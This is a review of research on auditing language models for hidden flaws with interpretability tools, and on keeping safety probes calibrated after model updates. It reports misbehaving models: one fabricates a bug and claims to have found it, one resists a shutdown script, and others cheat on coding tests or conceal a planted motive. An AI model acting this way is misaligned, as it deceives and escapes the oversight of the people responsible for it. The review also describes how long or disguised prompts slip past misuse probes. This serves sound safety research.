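The team also tested five white-box tools: SAEs, the logit lens, activation oracles and two kinds of steering. On the easiest models, which were trained on documents and had the weaker protection against confession, the tools averaged a 46.9% success rate, compared with 40.2% for plain chat. Honesty steering scored 11 points below plain chat on these models, so the other four tools must have averaged about 51%. Activation oracles and a steering vector made from prompts that draw out confessions did best, while SAEs and the logit lens helped little on any type of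 model. On models with the stronger protection, the white-box tools averaged 3 to 4 points below plain chat.

The models that were hardest to audit were trained on conversations and had the stronger protection. On these models, no tool of either kind beat plain chat by more than 2.1 points, and nine of the twelve tools did worse than plain chat.

### Why useful evidence may not help an investigator

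A tool that only adds information shouldn't make an investigator worse. Sheshadri and colleagues found that some of their agents barely used the tools. In two thirds of runs where agents had text completion without the helper, they never tried it. When they used prefilling, they often made the model begin with words it would probably have chosen anyway.

Other tools distracted agents from better methods. Agents that read the Petri summaries questioned the model about a third as often as agents with only chat, and half of them used those questions to test ideas from Petri, such as whether the model wanted to preserve itself. Agents detected a model's excessive concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs without Petri, but in only 37 with it. Petri did help with a model that deferred to users even when they were wrong, raising the number of detections from 17 to 41. Honesty steering distracted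 agents in a different way, because steered models often confessed to faults they did not have and the agents followed these false leads.

Good evidence helps an audit only if it leads the agents to the right hypothesis. For the model that cheated on coding tests, the SAE showed an entry for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. This was closely related to the flaw, but the agents asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. They also misread black-box evidence when Petri's summaries described a model becoming steadily more enthusiastic during a conversation, which they mistook for flattery.

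A stronger investigator might make better use of the same tools. Haiku 4.5 was one of Anthropic's smaller models, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect a helper model to help less as agents improve. The results are therefore more useful for comparing tools under similar conditions than for predicting how a current agent would do. They also show that checking whether a tool's output contains the answer isn't enough to judge the tool. The team used this check when developing its tools, and several of them still did not help the agent.

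### When a better question would have worked

Another difficulty is that looking inside the model can seem essential when an SAE is compared only with chat. One model in this benchmark, trained on documents, was sceptical of AI regulation when users asked about specific laws. The agent discovered this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 with SAEs, which showed entries about AI governance that led the agent to ask about policy. Prefilling with a helper model, which changes only how the model is asked, succeeded in 15 of 16 runs.

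*Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) calls this problem the elicitation confounder. A white-box tool may seem to help only because it reveals something the investigator could have learned by asking the model. To separate the tool's contribution from what questioning could reveal, the study controlled what a model would say about itself.

Researchers fine-tuned 720 copies of a small model, Gemma 2 2B, to make yes-or-no decisions about cases described by ten fields. In one scenario, the model decides whether to break a safety policy, and its hidden rule may depend on whether logging is off, whether oversight is low and whether the risk exceeds a threshold. A third of the models learned to explain their real rule, a third learned no explanation, and a third learned to confidently explain a false rule based on other fields.

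The investigator saw ten cases with the model's decisions, sometimes with the output of one tool on the same cases. One language model inferred a rule from this, and another used the rule to predict the decisions on 90 new cases. Zhong and colleagues prove a limit on how much a tool can add:

*0 ≤ best accuracy with the tool − best accuracy without it ≤ √(I / 2)*

Here *I* is the information the tool's output adds about a new decision, beyond what the investigator can get from the examples and the model's explanation. It is measured in nats (one bit is about 0.69 nats). If *I* is 0.005, the tool can raise the best possible accuracy by at most √0.0025, or 5 percentage points. If the explanation gives the whole rule, *I* is 0 and no tool can improve on the best use of that explanation. A real investigator may still do better with the tool, but only because the investigator had not made full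 use of what it could learn by asking the model.

| Added to the ten examples | Honest explanations | No explanations | Misleading explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 73.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanation | 81.8% | 76.4% | 73.1% |
| Gradient attribution | 75.8% | 77.9% | 77.6% |
| Relevance patching, a refined form of gradient attribution | 79.4% | 79.7% | 78.7% |
| Logit lens | 72.8% | 74.6% | 75.5% |
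| SAE entries | 72.0% | 74.9% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 70.7% | 73.3% | 75.5% |

When models explained themselves honestly, asking them worked best. When they gave no explanation or a false one, gradient attribution improved accuracy by roughly 3 to 5 points. SAEs, the logit lens and circuit tracing did not reliably help in any condition.

Zhong and colleagues measured whether each tool's score for a field depended on the hidden rule or only on which field it was. Whether the rule used a field explained about 56% of the variation in scores from relevance patching, but only about 2% for the logit lens, where the identity of the field explained 47%. The logit lens mostly showed that the model had read the word "colour", for example, whether or not colour affected the decision. Critics have long raised a similar problem with probes. Gradients are computed from the answer itself, so they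 are closer to what the investigator wants to know.

Attribution identified the right fields better than the overall accuracy suggests. Without explanations, relevance patching raised a combined score for naming the right fields and no others from 61.6% to 78.4%. Attribution didn't show the thresholds, so the investigator could know that risk mattered but not that the cut-off was 70. On the most complicated rules, which used four fields, every method was close to 60% accurate.

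Even the gain from attribution deserves some caution. A simple program that searched for short decision trees consistent with the ten examples scored 78.5% on models with misleading explanations, almost as high as relevance patching, without looking inside the models. But the program was given the form of the rule, which a real auditor would not know. The SAEs, which came from Gemma Scope, were at a disadvantage because they predated the fine-tuning. They could contain entries for the fields but had not been trained on a model that used the hidden rules. Still, an AI research agent spent about a day trying 78 variations, including several with SAEs, and improved on relevance patching by only 1 or 2 points.

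### An NLA finds the hidden motive

The strongest result for a white-box tool comes from the model with the hidden motive. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave the game to an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had no knowledge of the paper by Marks's team. They trained an NLA and an SAE without the synthetic documents, so neither could be used to search them. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), agents with an NLA but no access to the training data found the motive in 12% to 15% of runs. Agents without an NLA found it in less than 3%, even with other interpretability tools.

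In a typical success, the agent asked for something like a recipe, noticed chocolate in the response and ran the NLA over it. Some explanations described the behaviour as an example of "known reward model biases", most often at the token that marks the start of the assistant's turn. The SAE had an entry for chocolate in recipes but none that connected it to reward models. NLAs helped agents see what the odd habits had in common, but did not help them find noticeably more of them.

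An auditor could make up for the low success rate by running the agent many times. If each run had an independent 13% chance of success, ten runs would include at least one success about 75% of the time (1 − 0.87¹⁰). But most of the ten reports would be wrong, and the auditor would still have to work out which to believe.

The agent also had advantages that an auditor of a new model would lack. The NLA read a layer just before the middle of the model, where earlier research on the same model had found a feature for reward-model bias. NLAs trained on a layer two thirds of the way through often mentioned particular biases but never reward models. The team had also changed the grading rules to give credit for evidence from a model's internals, which earlier rules had undervalued. They checked the new rules against 22 reports they had graded by hand.

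The elicitation confounder may apply here too, in an unusual form. The NLA's verbaliser is a copy of the model under study, so it had already learned about the invented paper, even though the NLA's training data never mentioned it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think NLA training brought out this knowledge. Training that takes less compute might get a copy of the model to reveal the same thing without reading any activations. That would still give an auditor with access to the weights a useful way to get past the model's training to conceal its motive.

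Training data remained the better source when agents searched the right part of it. Agents given only the first stage's data often searched for "reward model" and found the invented paper almost immediately, and adding an NLA did not help them. Agents given all the training data did worse because they assumed the cause lay in the later stages and spent most of their time searching there. NLAs improved these agents' success rate.

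### The J-lens on models with known flaws

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* applies the J-lens to the same hidden motive. The words "reward" and "bias" often appeared among the 25 highest-scoring tokens at the start of a response, whether the user asked for banana bread, asked the model about itself, or asked "What is 17 times 23?" Neither word appeared for a version of the model without the motive. The logit lens showed neither word for questions about the model with the motive or its recipes.

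The researchers also tested a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks and had then become misaligned in other ways. On ordinary coding requests, the lens showed words such as "fake", "secretly" and "trick" as the model began to answer. It showed almost none of them in a normal model. The words appeared even before reinforcement learning, after training on documents about cheating. Safety training later reduced but did not remove them.

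These tests are easier than an auditing game because the researchers knew which words to count. "Reward" and "bias" appeared among ordinary words such as "chat", "assistant" and "bot", and an auditor without a clean version of the model for comparison might have ignored them. The results show that the lens can detect these flaws, but not how often an investigator would use it to find them successfully. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, the outside reviewer expects the lens to be moderately useful for auditing Google's Gemini models.

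In real audits, the lens has mostly helped explain behaviour that someone had already noticed. During a coding session, Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't find a bug it was asked to find, so it inserted one and claimed to have found it. The lens showed "panic" as the model changed its plan and "fake" as it began to add the bug, before the model had written anything about deception. These words might help an investigator understand the decision, but a careful reader would have caught the fabrication from the transcript alone.

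### Predicting the behaviour of real models

In all these games, researchers planted the flaws. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen and colleagues instead looked for odd behaviour that nobody had planted. They sampled 30 responses from models to each prompt, with prompts taken mostly from real conversations. An AI investigator picked out surprising behaviour, then edited the prompt in different ways to find the cause.

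For example, Gemma 3 27B explained a piece of code containing this formula:

*result = floor(random number × max) + min*

With *max* = 10 and *min* = 2, the formula's result can be anything from 2 to 11, but Gemma usually gave the range as 2 to 9. When the investigator renamed the two variables *a* and *b*, the number of responses with this error fell from 26 of 30 to 1 of 30. The original names had apparently caused the model to misinterpret the formula.

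Experiments like this provide a test with known answers. An agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 saw the original conversation and a proposed edit, and had to predict whether the edit would change the behaviour. It could consult an activation oracle, an NLA or an SAE up to five times. In the test set, an edit counted as having an effect if it changed how often the behaviour occurred by at least 50 percentage points, and as having no effect if the change was at most 15 points.

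None of the tools helped the agent. On 1,294 proposed edits for Gemma, using a tool changed the agent's AUC by between −0.012 and +0.004, depending on the tool and settings, and none of the changes was statistically significant. The result was similar for a second model and with agents from OpenAI and Google. Claude Fable 5 spent a night trying to improve the prompts and settings, without success.

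The tools' output influenced the agents' predictions, sometimes correcting a wrong one and sometimes making a correct one wrong. The output usually mentioned both the part of the prompt that the edit would change and the behaviour in question, but it almost never connected the two. Among edits that changed the behaviour, the NLA's text described that part of the prompt as a cause of the behaviour for only 0.6%.

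The study deliberately let the agent read activations but not change them, because intervening would come close to running the experiment it was supposed to predict. This rule excluded steering, so the result isn't evidence against steering. An auditor wouldn't need any of these tools for the code example, since editing the prompt is easy and gives the answer directly. Karvonen and colleagues treat the test as a stand-in for questions that no edit can settle, such as whether an unspoken suspicion of being tested caused a model to behave well. If a tool can't identify causes that researchers can check, there is less reason to trust its answers to those questions.

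Many researchers would defend the tools as a way to suggest hypotheses, not to choose between them. Karvonen and colleagues tested this defence on four published NLA case studies, including the one in which Claude Opus 4.6 answered English prompts in Russian. They described only the behaviour to two older Claude models, whose training predated the NLA paper, and asked for five possible causes. In every case, the cause the NLA had suggested was among the first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. So asking a language model for ideas might have worked as well. However, the NLA's repeated references to Russian gave a reason to start with one particular cause, which a list of guesses does not. Reading activations may also be more useful for scanning thousands of transcripts that nobody has found suspicious.

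### How planted flaws differ from natural ones

White-box tools did better in some games with planted flaws than on natural behaviour, perhaps partly because of how researchers plant flaws. They usually fine-tune a model on many texts about one subject, and the model may fit those texts most easily by representing that subject all the time. This would explain why "reward" appeared when a user asked for 17 times 23.

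A simple strategy is to look in the activations for any concept that has no obvious connection to the conversation. Karvonen and colleagues point out that this works for models trained to keep a secret word, and for the model with the hidden motive. It wouldn't have worked for Gemma's coding mistake, because the cause was in the prompt, so nothing in the activations would have seemed unrelated to the conversation.

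Even among planted flaws, the training method greatly affects how often an audit succeeds. In the benchmark by Sheshadri and colleagues, the average success rate across tools was 51.3% on the easiest type of model and 22.2% on the hardest, although both types had the same 14 behaviours. Nobody knows which type is more like a future model with a flaw that wasn't planted, so a tool tested on only one type could look much better or worse than it really is.

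Zhong and colleagues argue that failures on planted flaws are still informative, because a tool that can't find a simple rule in a small model under favourable conditions is unlikely to solve a harder problem. That seems right for arbitrary rules about colours and thresholds, but it is less clear for something like deception. Deception comes up constantly in training data, so a dictionary or lens may represent it much better than an invented rule. A failure in their test is therefore a good reason to doubt that a tool can recover a model's exact decision rule, but a weaker reason to doubt that it can detect an intention to deceive.

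The model that learned to cheat on coding tasks is probably closer to a natural case. Researchers gave it documents about cheating and then trained it in real coding environments, where it cheated often and developed other bad behaviour it hadn't been directly taught. But the J-lens already showed the suspicious words when the model had seen only the documents, so some of the signal may have come from this artificial part of the training.

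The behaviours that Karvonen and colleagues studied arose on their own, but most were ordinary mistakes that the models had no reason to hide. A more convincing test would use a flaw that nobody planted, that the model conceals, and whose cause researchers have since confirmed. The Russian replies come close, but the model wasn't hiding anything.

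## What has to be rebuilt when a method or a model changes

A safety tool can become outdated when researchers introduce a better method or the developer releases a new model. In either case, the team can reuse some of its work. A team that replaces an SAE with a probe can keep its labelled examples, and a team that moves a probe to a new model can keep its training code.

### The parts of a safety tool

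A monitor that flags harmful requests requires access to the model's activations, labelled examples, a method such as a probe, a threshold for raising an alarm, tests of how well the monitor works, and people who can interpret its output. An auditing tool requires much the same things, though it may not have a threshold.

| Part | After a change of method | After a change of model |
|---|---|---|
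| Access to activations | Mostly survives | Needs adapting to the new layers |
| Labelled data | Survives | Survives if the labels describe the text |
| Probe, SAE, NLA or lens | Replaced | Needs refitting, or at least checking |
| Threshold | Needs resetting | Needs resetting |
| Validation tests | Survive, but need rerunning | Survive, but need rerunning |
| Skill in reading the output | Partly survives | Mostly survives |

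Labelled data stays usable longest when a method or model changes. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's safeguards against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The team had trained classifiers that read only the text of a conversation. It then trained probes on the same conversations and found that about a quarter of the data was enough. A label such as "harmful" describes the text, so it stays correct whichever model or method processes that text. A label for whether one particular model was lying is harder to reuse with another model.

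Validation tests can be reused for the same reason. Anthropic tested NLAs on an auditing game it had already used for earlier tools, so the results could be compared. But tests can become less useful over time. For example, auditors learn much less from a honeypot once models recognise it.

Probes, SAEs, NLAs and the J-lens can all work from the residual stream, so a team switching between them can keep most of the software that records it. But Anthropic's best probe reads every layer, an NLA reads only one, and fitting a J-lens requires gradients as well as activations.

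Some of the skill needed to read a tool's output is specific to the method. SAEs and attribution graphs need trained researchers to interpret them, according to Anthropic, while anyone can read an NLA's text. Reading it well still takes practice. Blasi Núñez and colleagues gave an AI agent NLA descriptions of how fine-tuning had changed models trained to give bad advice. The descriptions usually opened with the genre of a text, such as "Blog-style article tone", and mentioned the subject of the bad advice only in passing. The agent mistook the recurring genre labels for the main finding and usually missed the misalignment. An experienced reader would learn to skip those labels, but that wouldn't help them interpret a probe or an SAE.

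### The cost of refitting each method

The methods differ enormously in how much work a new model creates.

| Method | What a team fits for each model | Reported computing cost |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | One list of weights, from labelled examples | Little more than running the examples through the model |
| SAE suite | A large dictionary for each layer, plus descriptions of the entries | About 8 GPU-hours to train a describer for a 27-billion-parameter model, not counting the SAEs |
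| NLA | Two language models for each layer studied | About 580 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning for a 27-billion-parameter model |
| J-lens | One table of numbers for each layer | About 8 GPU-hours for a 397-billion-parameter model |

A probe needs the least computing of the four but is the only one that needs labels. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained each probe on at most 700 examples.

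The J-lens needs no labels and takes nearly as little compute to fit. *JLence*, an independent reimplementation, fitted it to open models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters on a single laptop, using a few hundred lines of code. The figure in the table comes from the outside reviewer's fit, which used four prompts, so a more careful fit would take more compute.

An NLA takes far more training. After the initial supervised training, Bazzani and Mossing ran 500 steps of reinforcement learning to build one for a single layer of Qwen3-8B.

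Training a small model to describe a larger model's activations can take less compute than training the larger model to describe its own. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* compares these two approaches, using a 4-billion-parameter model to describe the activations of a 12-billion-parameter one. The smaller model reduced the time for each pass through the data from 7.1 to 2.7 GPU-hours in the first stage of training and from 26.5 to 11.6 in the second. Its error on new examples was about 4% higher. The reduction in GPU-hours came partly from storing the activations in advance, so that the larger model did not have to stay in memory during training.

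Rebuilding an SAE suite takes a different kind of work, because the suite covers many layers and each SAE needs a great deal of data. The entries then need labels. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) reports training a language model to write these labels in about two hours on four GPUs for a 27-billion-parameter model, so labelling need not be the main obstacle.

### Old probes on updated models

Duan tested whether probes need refitting when the new model is only a fine-tuned version of the old one. He trained probes on Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 2.5 7B to detect harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal data, and prompts that a model should refuse. The probes were then frozen and applied to updated versions of the same models.

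Quantization, which stores a model's weights less precisely to save memory, lowered the AUC by 0.05 or more in only 1% to 3% of cases. Fine-tuning caused a drop that large in 43% to 54% of cases, and in about 14% the AUC ended up below 0.70, which Duan counts as unusable. Across all the updates, probes for personal data failed most often (57%) and refusal probes least often (8%). The refusal probes held up well even though one of the updates trained the model to refuse harmful requests, so retraining a behaviour doesn't always break the probe that monitors it.

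The information had usually survived in a slightly different form. New probes trained on the updated models recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUC. Duan also found a repair that needs no labels. An engineer runs the same prompts through both models and fits a matrix *A* that converts the new activations into the old ones. The old probe then reads the converted activation:

*score = w · (A h_new) + b*

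This repaired all 111 cases that needed it. Duan set a low standard, counting a repair as successful if it recovered half of the lost AUC or brought the AUC above 0.70, but the results were often much better. For personal data, the best repaired probes scored 0.853 to 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the update.

### Thresholds drift even when rankings don't

An update can move a probe's scores past the threshold without changing their order, which is all that AUC measures. If the scores of harmless prompts follow a bell curve, the share that the monitor wrongly flags is

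*false alarm rate = 1 − Φ((T − mean) / standard deviation)*

where *T* is the threshold and Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a value. With a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, a threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of harmless prompts. If an update raises the mean to 0.5, the same threshold flags 3.4%. If the standard deviation also grows to 1.2, it flags 6.4%. As long as the scores of harmful prompts shift and stretch in the same way, the AUC stays exactly the same, so anyone checking only the AUC would see no problem.

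In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) tested probes on publicly released models. They set thresholds to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced the model and kept the probe and threshold. In the worst case, the false alarm rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. The AUC changed by no more than 0.006 in each of their 18 main tests.

The opposite failure, missing harmful prompts, is more dangerous because nobody complains about an alarm that doesn't go off. When Mistral-7B-Instruct went from version 0.1 to 0.2, the share of harmful prompts detected fell from 74% to 37% and the false alarm rate fell to about a twentieth of its old level, although the AUC fell only from 0.978 to 0.973.

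The false alarm rate at least doubled in eight of nine tests in the first half of the study, which mostly compared base models with their chat versions. In the second half, which mostly tested updates to models that already had chat training, it doubled in two of nine tests and more than halved in one. The two halves also used different prompt formats, so Shire and Kim do not conclude that later updates are safer.

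Resetting the threshold is easy. The team keeps a set of harmless prompts, scores them with the new model, and moves the threshold to the level that flags 1% of them. In the first half of the study, this brought the average false alarm rate to between 0.96 and 1.02 times the target without any new labels. But the stored prompts have to resemble real traffic. Shire and Kim cite another 2026 study in which the reset worked only when the prompts came from the same population as those used to validate the original threshold.

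The same stored prompts can show whether a reset is necessary. Shire and Kim put the mean and standard deviation of the new scores into the bell-curve formula and raised a warning if the estimated false alarm rate had doubled or halved. Across many layers of the models in the first half, this check caught 92% of the updates that had actually caused such a change and gave false warnings for about 10% of the others. A check based on Duan's AUC criteria caught 2%.

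The reset is also necessary after Duan's repair. Shire and Kim tried two ways of fitting the matrix *A*. Both preserved the AUC, but one left the false alarm rate off by a factor of at least 1.5 in every test, and the other did so in about half of them. A team that realigns a probe and checks only its AUC could therefore deploy a badly calibrated monitor.

Another approach is to design probes to be portable from the start. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) describes each activation by how it relates to the activations of a fixed set of "anchor" texts, rather than by its raw values. These relations can stay much the same if an update rotates the whole activation space. Shire and Kim report that such probes lost less AUC than ordinary ones across updates of Qwen 2.5. These probes would still need a threshold check, because the false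 alarm rate can change even when AUC is stable.

### SAEs and NLAs on fine-tuned models

There is less evidence on whether SAEs still work after a model changes, but it gives reason for caution. In the DeepMind test, the SAEs did worse than linear probes even after further training on chats. Duan also cites a study in which quantization damaged SAE features even though the model predicted text about as well as before. Quantization had barely affected the probes, so a team whose probes still work after an update can't assume that its SAEs do too.

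Blasi Núñez and colleagues tested four openly released NLAs on fine-tuned versions of the models the NLAs were trained for. Most of these versions were Taboo models, which conceal a secret word. The researchers measured how much of the variation in the activations the NLAs' descriptions could still explain.

| Fine-tuned version | Change in the share of variance explained |
|---|---|
| Taboo versions of Qwen 2.5 7B | Rose by 0.08 to 0.12 |
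| Taboo versions of two Gemma 3 models | Little change on Taboo prompts, slight rise on neutral ones |
| Taboo versions of Llama 3.3 70B | Fell by 0.24 to 0.39 on Taboo prompts and 0.06 to 0.10 on neutral ones |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, trained further on over 5.5 trillion tokens | Fell so far that the NLA was unusable |

Light fine-tuning therefore doesn't always require a new NLA, but heavy retraining does. Llama's reduced figures were comparable to those for the original Qwen model, because the Llama NLA had started from a higher level. Llama's results would still worry an auditor, because fine-tuning changed the activations three to five times as much on prompts related to the new behaviour as on neutral ones, and the Llama NLA lost most of its accuracy on those prompts. An NLA that passes this test on a new model still needs the usual checks for invented details.

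In the same study, the activation difference lens, which needs no training for each model, did better than the NLA at identifying what fine-tuning had taught the models that gave bad advice. It combines the logit lens, steering and a simple way of getting a model to describe an activation. Its average grade was 3.55 out of 5, compared with 2.67 for the NLA and 1.80 for an agent that could only question the models. The comparison covers just three models, but a method that doesn't have to be retrained for each model is attractive when a developer releases new versions often.

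### Probes in Gemini and Claude

In January 2026, Google and Anthropic both published accounts of probes they had built to catch misuse. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. Their findings informed probes that Google has since deployed in Gemini.

Long prompts were the hardest problem. An ordinary linear probe averages its scores over every token, so a short harmful request can go undetected in a long prompt. Suppose the request's 100 tokens score 10 each and all other tokens score −1. In a prompt of 1,000 tokens, the average is 0.1, which is above a threshold of 0. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, it is about −1. Kramár and colleagues therefore designed a probe that computes a weighted average over every window of ten tokens and keeps the highest result, which in this example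 is 10 for both prompts.

| Classifier | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long ordinary prompts | Known jailbreaks missed | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, averaged over all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% | 70.5% | 6.2% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 3.0% | 8.6% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% | 2.4% | 3.5% |
| Attention probe, best ten-token window | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.4% | 2.6% |
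| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 3.3% | 2.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to classify the prompt | 6.1% | 0.7% | 8.7% | 2.0% |

The overall error weights a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, because attacks are rare and most users are harmless. With different weights, the ranking could change. The linear probe with a moving average raised so many false alarms because it takes the highest score, and a long prompt has more harmless passages that might score highly.

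Training directly on long prompts gave the lowest error of the probes in the table, but it cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. The activations no longer fitted in the chips' memory, so the team had to build software to move them in and out. The window design achieved almost the same result with short training prompts, which saved the team from rebuilding its data and infrastructure.

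The chosen probe cost over 10,000 times less to run than a language model doing the same job, but it missed 26% of attacks spread over several turns of conversation and 42% of attacks that another model had disguised as stories. Sending only the cases that the probe classified with low confidence to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than using Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost, though the margins of error are wide.

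The team could compare 16 classifiers, including three language models, because it scored them all on the same nine sets of prompts. A fixed way of scoring probes also let Google's AlphaEvolve, a system that improves programs automatically, try about 2,500 designs. A team with good data and tests can therefore automate part of the search for its next method.

Anthropic's system, as Cunningham and colleagues describe it, also uses a probe to decide which conversations need a closer look. The probe scores every conversation as Claude writes its answer. If the score is high enough, a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the text, and the system combines the two:

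*final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score*

In December 2025, Anthropic ran this system alongside Claude Sonnet 4.5 on real traffic, without letting it act on the results. The probe passed on about 5.5% of traffic for further checking, and the full system flagged 0.05%. The full system used about 40 times less computing than running a text classifier on all traffic. In separate tests, mistakes overlapped less between the probe and a text classifier than between two text classifiers, which helps explain why combining the probe with a classifier worked well.

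But the probe flagged harmless scientific questions more often than the text classifiers did. Its strong AUC-style results on short conversations also don't show how well it handles long ones, because the tests of individual classifiers cut conversations off at 20,000 tokens, and Google's worst failures came with far longer prompts.

In Anthropic's system, a change of model affects the probe more than the text classifier. The probe uses the model's activations, which came from Claude Sonnet 4 in the early experiments and come from Sonnet 4.5 in the production version. The text classifier uses only the conversation, so it can work with a new model without refitting, though its builders should still test it on the new model's answers.

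### An illustrative cost calculation

A simple formula shows how these costs add up over several years:

*cost = R + kM + g(f + v)*

*R* is the reusable work, mainly data, tests and recording software. *M* is the work specific to one method, and *k* is the number of methods the team adopts. *g* is the number of model releases, and each release requires *f* work for refitting and *v* work for checking that the tool still works.

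To illustrate with invented numbers, let *R* = 40 weeks of work, *M* = 60 weeks, *k* = 3, *g* = 8 and *f* + *v* = 10 weeks. The total is 40 + 180 + 80 = 300 weeks. If the team ties its data and tests so closely to each method that it has to rebuild them every time, the total includes *R* three times and rises to 380 weeks.

The formula treats *R* as fully reusable, which is slightly optimistic. If a quarter of *R* needs replacing at each of the two changes of method, the total is 320. The formula also assumes that the team retires each method when it adopts the next. Keeping all three methods in use through all eight releases would triple the upkeep, for a total of 460.

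Frequent model releases can add more work than replacing methods does. With 24 releases instead of eight, upkeep alone would take 240 weeks, more than the 180 spent on building three methods. A new method can then be worth developing because it is easier to refit, even if it detects nothing that the old one missed. If it reduces *f* + *v* from 20 weeks to 10, six releases are enough to recover its 60 weeks of development.

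## Where laboratories and auditors should put their effort

By December 2026, the interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic had both moved away from trying to explain whole models. They still examine models' internals, but now choose projects mainly for their expected use in safety work. Some researchers think this approach will miss discoveries that nobody can plan, while others think the teams should have changed years earlier. Outside auditors are also limited by how much of a model the laboratory lets them see.

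### Google DeepMind's measurable tasks

Nanda, Engels and colleagues call their approach pragmatic interpretability. A team starts with a problem that someone must solve for artificial general intelligence to go well, then picks a proxy task, a measurable stand-in for it. Nanda and colleagues recommend trying the simplest methods first, such as prompting, steering, probing and reading the model's written reasoning, and designing new ones only if these fail. Researchers can still follow their curiosity, but they should start in a setting they know to be useful, limit the time they spend, and then test their findings on a proxy task.

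The history of SAEs supports working in this order, since researchers put a great deal of work into them before broad tests showed that they rarely beat a linear probe. Nanda gave another example in an interview with the podcaster Robert Wiblin, recorded in July 2025. A model working through ten maths problems had interfered with a script meant to shut it down, even when researchers asked it to allow the shutdown. This looked like self-preservation, but when one of Nanda's colleagues read the model's reasoning, he or she found that it treated the shutdown as an obstacle to finishing the problems, or even as the puzzle to be solved.

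The colleague tested this explanation by changing the prompt. When the prompt said that allowing the shutdown mattered more than finishing, or that another model would take over, the resistance fell to zero. The model even allowed the shutdown when the prompt said that the researchers would then delete it and replace it with a better one. The team ended the project there, without examining the model's activations.

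*Balancing rigor and utility*, a review that broadly endorses the DeepMind approach, warns that the harder researchers optimise a proxy task, the further it tends to drift from the goal it stands for. For example, a deception probe trained on conversations in which the prompt tells the model to lie may learn to detect the instruction. Its score will then keep rising while it misses every lie the model tells unprompted.

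A team can guard against this by keeping a second task that nobody optimises for and replacing the first task when scores on the two diverge. That works only if someone can build the second task. For the hardest questions, such as how a model would behave if it were certain nobody was watching, researchers have no answers to score against.

### Anthropic's six to eighteen months

Anthropic's reasons have more to do with recent events. Lindsey says the company increasingly needs interpretability to understand misaligned behaviour, to catch it during training and deployment, and to anticipate how training will shape a model's alignment. The team has put significant effort into investigating recent cybersecurity incidents, including one connected with testing by the UK AI Security Institute. Lindsey also wants explanations of such incidents that the public can follow. The team is continuing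 its basic research on how models think and how they generalise what they learn in one setting to others.

An investigation of this kind doesn't fit neatly into DeepMind's scheme. The incident happened once, so investigators have no set of labelled cases for comparing methods, and nobody may have thought of the right explanation yet. A tool that suggests hypotheses is useful here even if it is often wrong, as long as investigators can check its suggestions by changing the context and running the model again.

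Oracles, NLAs and SAEs failed to help an agent predict the effects of editing a prompt, which is a reason to be cautious about them. Investigators who can rerun the model should spend most of their time doing that. They have to rely more on readings of activations when a rerun can't settle the question, but in those cases nobody can check the readings.

Interpretability methods can also change a lot in 18 months. A project that began 18 months before Lindsey's announcement would have started in June 2025, before anyone had published activation oracles, NLAs or the J-lens. A team planning that far ahead would do better to commit to a problem, such as detecting when a model invents its results, collect examples of invented results, and choose a method as late as possible.

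A team busy explaining the last incident may miss a different kind of incident next time. Anthropic presumably relies on the basic research it has kept to reduce this risk. Whether that is enough depends on how much staff time the research gets in a month with a serious incident, which a statement of priorities can't determine in advance.

### The case for long-term understanding

Richard Ngo, who has worked at both DeepMind and OpenAI, objected to the DeepMind plan, arguing that planning research this way discourages discovery because people can only plan towards results they can already imagine. The logit lens, for instance, began as exploration in 2020, and six years later investigators are using its descendant, the J-lens, to help explain misbehaviour.

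DeepMind's plan allows for exploration, so the disagreement is partly about how soon researchers should have to show that an idea works. Time limits may matter less than they seem to. SAEs would have met almost any time limit because they immediately produced striking results on a small model. An early comparison with a linear probe would have revealed more than a time limit, without stopping anyone from exploring.

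The blogger yogesh makes a different objection in *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*. Researchers could judge interpretability by whether it teaches them something about the model or by whether it improves a practical result, but yogesh argues that anyone who tries to do both will end up doing only the second. Methods that use a model's internals take extra work, yet they have to compete with black-box methods that don't. The research that survives is then whatever performed best in that comparison, which may not be what taught researchers the most. yogesh suspects that NLAs fail by both standards, because nobody can trace which part of an activation led to an explanation, and the explanation may describe thoughts the model never had.

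That is too harsh on NLAs, which helped agents find a hidden motive that they rarely found with other tools, but the general worry has some support. In the same interview, Nanda described a well-known experiment in which researchers edited a model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edit passed a demanding test, because the model also gave train directions to Rome when asked how to reach the tower. Later work showed that if a prompt said "I love the Eiffel Tower" and then asked where Barack Obama was born, the model answered Rome. The edit had made the new fact so strong that it overrode everything else, and the old fact was probably still in the model.

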